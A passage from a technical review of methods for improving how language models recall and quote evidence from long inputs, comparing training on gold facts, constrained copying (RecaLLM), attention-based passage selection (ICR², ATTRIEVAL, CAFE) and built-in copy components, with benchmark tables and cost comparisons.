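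If those lines pass close to zero, a model that answers a question correctly half the time after clean reasoning would answer it correctly about 42 or 43 percent of the time after a false fact. That is a relative loss of around 15 percent, compared with 36 and 55 percent in the pooled figures. Most of the pooled difference would then be due to the difficulty of the questions.

Even the smaller effect may be partly an artifact. Some groups have as few as ten outputs, so their measured share of right answers varies by chance, and chance variation on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The slope would therefore be below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The researchers also did not insert the false facts, so an earlier error in the same output may have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

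In a simulation from the same study, choosing only outputs that mention facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 percent. Choosing only those whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3 percent. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9, 58.4 and 59.8 percent. Excluding false facts therefore added 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 points on EntityQuestions.

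Most of these questions need only one fact, and the false statements were background that the answer did not strictly depend on. In a multi-hop question, an invented sentence may supply a step that the answer depends on, so it could do more harm.

### How far errors carry through a chain

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measures how errors pass along a chain of four steps. It contains 967 multiple-choice questions, which models again answer without documents, along with a separate question for each step. In one example, the model has to identify the author of *Candida*, name his country, work out how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people, and find the political party founded that many years before 1968. The answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

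The researchers grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked about each one separately. When it got all four right, it still answered only about 60 percent of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. Some of the right answers to the steps must have been lucky guesses, since each question has four options, but the failures on the full questions resemble the reading errors in PRISM and DetouR.

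Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points when the model had all four steps right. The gain shrank as more steps failed, and with three failed steps, accuracy was 0.7 points lower than without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped the models combine facts they knew, but it could not make up for facts they lacked.

To measure how much damage an early error does, Gu and colleagues had models work through the steps in order, continuing either from their own earlier answers or from the correct ones. Without written reasoning, the models got the last step wrong 33.0 percent of the time when they continued from their own answers and 28.3 percent of the time when given the correct ones. On balance, errors carried forward from earlier steps therefore account for about 14 percent of the errors at the last step. In PRISM, perfect evidence had a similar effect on MuSiQue,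 reducing wrong answers by 11 percent.

The multiple-choice format probably reduces how often bad evidence leads to a wrong answer. A model that counts 36 committees instead of 35 will look for a party founded in 1932, and may still choose Fine Gael, founded in 1933, as the closest option. A model that has to write its own answer from a contract or a case file can't use a list of options to recover from such a mistake.

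## What training, constrained copying and attention-based selection repair

One way to measure how much a recall error lowers accuracy is to remove it and score the answers again. Several groups have built systems that each target one such error. Some train the model to copy gold facts, some block any word that would make a quotation inexact, and some choose passages by the model's attention weights instead of asking the model to name them. Most of these repairs change several things at once, so a fair test needs a comparison in which only the repair differs.

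### Training on the gold facts

Li and colleagues trained Command-R, the model that recalled the sentence about the Siri Remote, to copy the gold facts and then answer from them. The training maximizes the average, over all training examples, of

log p(z* | q, c) + log p(y* | z*, q, c)

Here z* is the list of gold facts, y* is the reference answer, q is the question and c is the context. The terms correspond to the two factors of the recall equation, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. The first term is high when the model is likely to write the gold facts word for word, and the second is high when it is likely to give the reference answer after them. Because the second term always uses the gold list, the model gets no practice in answering from a list with gaps.

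The training questions came with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After training, the fabrication rate on HotpotQA fell from 61.1 to 0.29 percent, and evidence recall rose from 34.1 to 68.8 percent. With the same two-stage prompt, the exact match score rose from 53.3 to 76.7 percent.

Better lists can't account for all of this 23-point gain. Training on thousands of HotpotQA questions also teaches a model the wording of the dataset's answers, which helps it score higher on exact match. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of Command-R on the same questions to answer directly, without writing a list. Its score rose from 45.9 to 68.3 percent, a gain of 22.4 points without any recall step. The fair comparison is between the two trained models, where the recall step adds 8.4 points.

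The table shows how much higher the model scored with the recall step than with a direct answer, before and after training.

| Gain from the recall step on HotpotQA (points) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 7.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| After training | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 17.8 | 8.4 |

On inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the recall step helped about as much before training, when most of the recalled sentences had no match in the input, as it did after training, when nearly all of them were exact copies. Many of the unmatched sentences were therefore probably harmless paraphrases, or the model compensated for them by using the document, which was still in its context. The trained model started from a higher score, so a similar gain removed a larger share of its errors, 26 percent compared with 14.

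The trained recall step helped most on long inputs. As inputs grew from 4K to 128K tokens, the score of the model trained to answer directly fell from 72.8 to 57.4 percent, while that of the model trained to recall first fell only from 77.2 to 75.2. Neither model was trained to answer questions on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, so part of the gap may come from how well each kind of training carries over to longer inputs.

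On SQuAD, where the untrained recall step had lowered the score, the trained one raised it from 64.2 to 72.1 percent. Li and colleagues had blamed the earlier loss on lists that were too long, and training on one-sentence lists should have fixed that. But the SQuAD average is less reliable than the HotpotQA average, because context length alone can't explain why the scores fell and then rose again. The recall model scored 89.8 percent at 4K, 63.0 at 8K and 78.2 at 32K, and the direct model also dipped at 8K.

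The recall model also outscored the direct model on two datasets it had not been trained on, by 71.5 percent to 59.7 on StrategyQA and 74.4 percent to 71.7 on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues did not report fabrication rates for these datasets, so it is unclear whether the model would copy as faithfully from unfamiliar documents such as contracts.

Omissions were harder to train away than inventions. After training, the lists still lacked 31 percent of the gold facts, and 23 percent of the HotpotQA answers were wrong. Evidence recall was 69.5 percent at 4K tokens and 67.0 percent at 128K, so context length caused few of the remaining omissions.

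### When the distractors look relevant

Li and colleagues padded their questions with random paragraphs, which are easy to tell from the gold ones. *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* instead introduces ICR², a benchmark whose distractors are easy to confuse with the right passage. For each question, five search systems find Wikipedia passages that match the question and its answer. The researchers discard any that overlap with a gold passage or contain the answer, then shuffle the rest with the gold passages to fill a 32,000-token input.

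GPT-4 Turbo scored 78 percent on one set of HotpotQA questions with random passages as filler, and 64 percent on another set with confusable passages as filler. Given only the gold passages, it scored 87 percent on the first set and 82 percent on the second. The random filler therefore lowered its score by 9 points and the confusable filler by 18.

The same researchers tried three repairs on Mistral-7B. The first was to train it with the two-term objective that Li and colleagues used. One version of the model copies out the relevant passages before it answers, and another writes only the passage numbers.

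The second repair selects passages by attention. For each attention head, the researchers record which passages get the most attention on a set of practice questions, and calculate what share of those passages are gold. They keep the heads with the highest shares. For a new question, they select the several passages that get the most attention from each of these heads, and the model answers from a short prompt that contains only those passages.

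The third repair adds a small module, trained together with the rest of the model, that scores each passage against the question and passes on only the highest-scoring ones.

| Mistral-7B, correct answers (%) | HotpotQA, random filler | MuSiQue, random filler | HotpotQA, confusable filler | Natural Questions, confusable filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 62 | 27 | 50 | 53 |
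| Trained to answer directly | 65 | 25 | 70 | 59 |
| Trained to copy passages first | 69 | 33 | 67 | 60 |
| Trained to name passage numbers first | 54 | 35 | 63 | 63 |
| Trained to copy, plus selection by attention | 79 | 39 | 71 | 63 |
| No training, gold passages only | 81 | 41 | 81 | 83 |

With random filler, the model trained to copy first averaged about 5 points more than the one trained to answer directly, over these two datasets and Natural Questions. With confusable filler, the two averaged the same over all four tasks of the benchmark. The 8.4-point gain on HotpotQA may therefore not hold for a file full of near-duplicates. The type of filler may not fully explain the difference, because all the training questions came from the benchmark with confusable filler, and a recall step may help more on unfamiliar data, as it did for Li and colleagues. Each score is also based on only 100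 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Selection by attention raised scores by up to 10 points with random filler. It helped much less with confusable filler, where scores stayed well below those obtained with the gold passages. Using the heads to select more passages raised the share of gold passages found but did not always improve the answers, because the selection also included more distractors. The separate scoring module failed on new data. With random filler, it found about 1 percent of the gold passages, and the HotpotQA score fell to 13 percent.

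The researchers also tested whether the trained model uses the document when its list of copied passages is incomplete. They blocked attention to the original input while the model wrote its answer, leaving only the copied passages. The average score stayed at 60 percent. The model had evidently learned to answer from its list, so keeping the document in the context would not have helped when the list lacked a fact.

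### Allowing only words that continue the source

Training makes invented quotations rare, while a program that controls the output can make them impossible. In RecaLLM, Whitecross and Rahimi let the model write a special marker at any point in its reasoning to open a recall span. Inside the span, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage already in the context. If the model has written the tokens r_1 to r_k since the marker, the allowed set is

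A(c, r_1…r_k) = { v : for some position i, c_i … c_{i+k−1} = r_1 … r_k and c_{i+k} = v }

The program finds every place in the searchable text c where the quotation so far occurs and collects the tokens that come next. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model can also close the span at any time.

In the contract from the discussion of copying by matching, clause 4 requires "written notice within 14 days" and clause 9 requires "written notice within 30 days". The model has quoted as far as "within", and in this invented example only four continuations have noticeable scores.

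| Next word | Score | Probability without the constraint (%) | Probability with the constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 66 | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 24 | 72 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| End of quotation | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The constraint prevents the model from inventing a notice period of 60 days, which it would most likely do otherwise. The model still has about a one in four chance of quoting clause 4 instead of clause 9, and it can also stop before the number that matters.

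The guarantee has another gap, because the searchable text includes everything the model has written so far. Whitecross and Rahimi included this text so that the model can recall its own intermediate results. But if the model has already written the clause with "60 days" in its reasoning, "60" becomes an allowed word, and the model can quote the clause it invented.

### Rewarding the right evidence

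The constraint does not teach a model what to recall, so Whitecross and Rahimi trained it in two stages. First, the model learned to use recall spans from about 1,600 examples of reasoning into which GPT-5.2 had inserted exact quotations. Then came reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions of ten types, with inputs of at most 10,000 tokens. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is

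R = 0.2·F + 0.4·(A + E)/2 + 0.4·(√((A + 0.01)(E + 0.01)) − 0.01)

where F measures whether the output has the right format, A the quality of the answer and E the quality of the recalled evidence, each from 0 to 1. The square root is high only when A and E are both high. With the right format, a correct answer without any gold evidence scores 0.44, and an output that is half right on both counts scores 0.60. The model therefore gains little from guessing correctly.

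To compute E, the program measures how many characters each gold passage shares with the recalled span that overlaps it most. If a gold passage has 400 characters and the span copies 100 of them, the overlap score is 2 × 100 / (400 + 100) = 0.4. For multi-hop questions, 0.4 already earns full credit, so copying the whole passage earns no more. Any 100 characters from the passage earn this credit, even if they leave out the sentence that answers the question.

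E also shrinks when the model quotes too often, halving for every four additional spans per 1,024 tokens beyond a certain allowance. Early in training, the models wrote 20 to 40 spans per output. This soon dropped to between 5 and 7, while the overlap with the gold passages kept rising.

### Exact wording or the right passage

Whitecross and Rahimi then trained two more versions of their Qwen2.5-7B model. One kept the evidence reward but could write freely inside its recall spans. The other kept the copying constraint but got no reward for recalling the right evidence. The scores are averages over inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

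| Score (%) | Multi-hop questions | Single-fact questions | Lookup, key stated | Lookup after reasoning | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RecaLLM | 62.2 | 63.4 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 71.3 |
| Without the copying constraint | 70.2 | 69.5 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Without the evidence reward | 54.8 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 65.5 |

Removing the constraint lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on the task where the model solves a maths problem and then looks up a random string. A single wrong character makes such an answer wrong. Removing it raised accuracy by 8 points on multi-hop questions and, on a separate benchmark, raised scores on questions about retrieved documents from 69.4 to 78.3 percent.

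Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that free writing gives the model useful flexibility. This could help in the Apple Remote example, where the source sentence begins with "The device". An exact copy must keep those words, but a model that writes freely can replace them with "The Apple Remote" to record which device it means. A constrained model that starts a quotation with the wrong words must also either continue with the words that follow in the source or give up the span.

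Removing the evidence reward had the opposite effect on multi-hop questions, lowering accuracy by 7.4 points even though every recalled span was still an exact copy. The version without the reward also stopped using recall on several tasks, including ranking passages by relevance. For multi-hop questions, the model needed to choose the right passage, and exact wording did not help. This fits the earlier finding that Command-R's recall step improved its HotpotQA score despite a fabrication rate of 61 percent. A low fabrication rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer multi-hop questions well.

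In the ablation, removing the evidence reward also removed the penalty for quoting too often, so the 7.4 points may reflect both changes. Whitecross and Rahimi do not report how many sentences the unconstrained version invented. They also did not train a version to answer directly. In the study by Li and colleagues, that comparison cut the apparent gain by almost two thirds. The nearest substitute is LoongRL-7B, a model of the same size that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning on long inputs without explicit recall spans. It averaged 89.5 percent on the RULER benchmark, compared with 92.8 for RecaLLM and 81.8 for the original Qwen model, so recall spans may account for only a small part of the improvement.

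The lookup result also doesn't show whether the original models failed to find the right row or failed to copy it. Once a constrained model has written the key "2880" and a comma, the table normally allows only one continuation, so the constraint determines which row is copied as well as keeping the copy exact. It can't determine which clause to copy when two begin alike.

Some failures remained on the longest inputs. With inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.9 percent on lookups after reasoning, but with inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens it scored 51.7 percent. At 96,000 tokens and above, it more often went back to answering without opening a recall span. Its summarization score also fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

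### Facts that the model attends to but leaves out

In a multi-hop question, a model may omit a fact because the question does not mention it. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues built a test for this called Deduction in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025). Two facts are hidden in separate sentences, that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy and that Nancy is 92, and the model is asked how old Quinn is.

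They separate search errors, where the model's reasoning lacks a needed fact, from reasoning errors, where the model has the facts but still answers wrongly. In 80 to 90 percent of cases, the reasoning included the sentence that the question directly points to, at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but recall of the second fact fell sharply as the input grew. Accuracy was another 15 to 20 percent below recall because of reasoning errors. When the researchers added both facts after the document, accuracy returned to 85 percent of its level without filler. Missing facts were therefore the main problem, but supplying them did not fully restore accuracy.

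The model recalled fewer of the facts when the prompt told it to start by retrieving useful information than when the prompt only asked it to reason step by step. This is evidence against using a recall step when what the model needs to find depends on something else it has to find first.

The model's attention often reached the fact that its output left out. In one failed case, the sentence with the second fact ranked about as high as the first in the attention of the earliest output tokens. The researchers' system, ATTRIEVAL, uses this in five steps:

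1. The model reasons about the question in the usual way, and the program records how much attention each output token pays to each input token, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.
2. The program splits the input into short pieces at punctuation marks.
3. It discards pieces that almost every output token attends to strongly, because these usually attract attention whatever the question.
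4. It ranks the remaining pieces by their average attention and keeps the top ten.
5. It adds these ten pieces to the prompt beside the question, and the model answers again with the document still in view.

| Correct answers at 32K (%), step-by-step reasoning → ATTRIEVAL | Deduction | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 57 | 18 → 23 | 58 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 → 81 | 29 → 45 | 68 → 69 |
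| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 → 40 | 23 → 18 | 54 → 48 |

The gains were large on the artificial test, mixed on MuSiQue and absent on HotpotQA. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A control experiment also weakens the explanation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with 150 random words and ranked the pieces by how much attention they received from those words. On Deduction, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 47 percent over all lengths with ordinary reasoning, 65 percent with pieces chosen through random words, and 74 percent with pieces chosen through its own reasoning. Two thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on the content of the model's reasoning. The hidden sentences in this test all start with a phrase about "special magic messages", so they may attract attention because they look out of place.

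### Ranking documents by attention instead of asking

*CAFE* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting documents by attention with prompting the model to name the relevant ones. The table shows the share of gold documents each method found with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Gold documents found (%) | HotpotQA, 8K | HotpotQA, 16K | HotpotQA, 32K | MuSiQue | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 64 | 51 | 38 | 58 | 91 |
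| Ranked by attention | 80 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 94 |

On HotpotQA, the model named fewer of the right documents as the input grew, but its attention still picked out more than three quarters of them. The methods were nearly equal on single-fact SQuAD questions. At least in this model, then, much of the apparent failure to find evidence in long inputs is a failure to report it.

The comparison favors attention somewhat, because the researchers used labeled practice questions to choose which attention heads to use, but used none for the naming prompt. Attention also works poorly in some settings. On HotpotQA with confusable passages, the attention method in *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* found only 13 percent of the gold passages using Mistral-7B without further training, and 85 percent after the model had learned to copy passages first.

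CAFE selects documents in two stages. In the first, four attention heads each pick the four documents that the question attends to most. The program drops all the others and puts the highest-ranked documents last, next to the question. In the second, each head in another set picks the two best documents from this shorter input. The program then raises the attention scores of these documents while the model answers. It keeps the others in the input because deleting them might remove a gold document.

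| Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, answers containing the reference answer (%) | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from all documents | 60.5 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Answer from documents the model named | 59.0 | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| CAFE | 70.0 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Answer from gold documents only | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

At 32,000 tokens, asking the model to name documents lowered accuracy by 11 points, because the model missed most of the gold documents and then had to answer without them. Choosing documents by attention raised accuracy by 15 points.

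The last row shows how many of the errors came from selection. At 32K, 46.5 percent of the direct answers were wrong. CAFE cut this by 15 points, and perfect selection would have cut it by another 8. The error rate was still 23.5 percent when the model saw only the gold documents, so about half of the original errors had a cause other than selection. On MuSiQue, that share was much larger. Llama answered 69.5 percent of the questions wrongly from all the documents, 63.5 percent with CAFE, and 61 percent from the gold documents alone. Each score is from 200 questions.

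Most of CAFE's gain came from its first stage, which drops documents. Removing that stage lowered its 8K score from 70.0 to 62.5 percent, while removing the second stage lowered it to 68.5 percent.

Peng and colleagues also blocked parts of the attention to see how the model combines two facts. Blocking attention between the two gold documents hardly changed the score, which went from 60.5 to 60.0 percent. Blocking attention from the question to one of them lowered it to 48.0 or 42.0 percent, depending on which, and blocking both lowered it to 29.5, not far above the 23.0 percent that the model scored without any documents. The model therefore connects the two facts only once it has the question, rather than while it reads the documents, so the selection has to keep both documents. The model still got 42 to 48 percent right with one gold document hidden, which is further evidence that many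 HotpotQA questions have shortcuts.

### A copy operation inside the model

The repairs so far all work on ordinary models. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models from scratch with a separate copy operation. At each step, the model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. An added component also gives a weight to every earlier position in the text and turns these weights into a second set of probabilities for the tokens found there. The final probability of a token v is

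p(v) = (1 − λ)·p_LM(v) + λ·p_copy(v)

where p_LM is the usual probability, p_copy is the total weight on earlier occurrences of v, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model chooses to copy.

In the contract example, suppose the usual probabilities are 0.5 for "60", 0.3 for "30" and 0.2 for "14". The copy component puts 0.8 of its weight on "30" and 0.2 on "14", and λ is 0.9. The final probabilities are 0.05 for "60", 0.75 for "30" and 0.20 for "14". An invented number becomes unlikely but remains possible, whereas RecaLLM's constraint would exclude it.

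The copy component improved simple retrieval in models that attend to only the last 256 tokens in each layer. When a number was hidden in up to 64,000 tokens of filler, these models found it 14.3 percent of the time without the component and 99.4 percent with it. For models with full attention, the average rose only from 49.7 to 54.8 percent. After training on HotpotQA, the short-window model with the copy component answered 34 percent of the questions exactly when given 500 distractor paragraphs. The version without it scored 15 percent with just 20 distractors.

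Godey and Artzi trace part of the difficulty of copying to the last layer of ordinary models, which turns a hidden state of about 2,000 numbers into scores for some 49,000 tokens. In training, the signal that corrects the model's errors has to pass back through this narrow layer, and in a small test model more than 99 percent of it was lost there. The copy component gives the signal a second path. When Godey and Artzi kept the component but blocked that path, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, and so have only 257 possible tokens, did not benefit from the component. Both results suggest that ordinary models copy badly partly because of how they learn, in addition to the competition for attention described earlier.

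Models with a copy component also reproduced long random sequences almost perfectly, while ordinary models of the same size did not. But in a random sequence, the last few tokens are usually enough to locate the source. Strings made from only two tokens, which frontier models often miscopy, would be a harder test. Without task-specific training, the largest model with a copy component (1.7 billion parameters) did little better on questions about several documents. With full attention, its score rose from 6.1 to 6.7 percent.

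### Costs and access

| Repair | Largest model tested | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training on gold facts | 35 billion parameters | about 30,000 labeled examples and a large training run |
| RecaLLM | 8 billion | 20,000 training questions and four GPUs; almost no extra time per answer |
| Selection by attention in ICR² | 8 billion | prior training to work well; about 15 percent more time per HotpotQA question |
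| ATTRIEVAL | 8 billion | no training, but roughly double the cost of each answer |
| CAFE | 8 billion | no training, but labeled questions for choosing the heads |
| Built-in copy component | 1.7 billion | training from scratch, with about 3 percent more computation |

All of these repairs need access to the model's parameters, its attention weights or the way it picks each token, so people who use a closed model through a chat window or a standard API can't apply them. These users can still get exact quotations by asking the model for passage numbers, as Agrawal and colleagues did, and having a program insert the corresponding text.

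The strongest models may no longer need help copying exact wording. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 invented no quotations, so a copying constraint would have had nothing to correct. Its usual error was to give a genuine quotation that supported only part of the claim. RecaLLM's reward would not reliably prevent this error, because a model can earn full credit by copying only part of the right passage.
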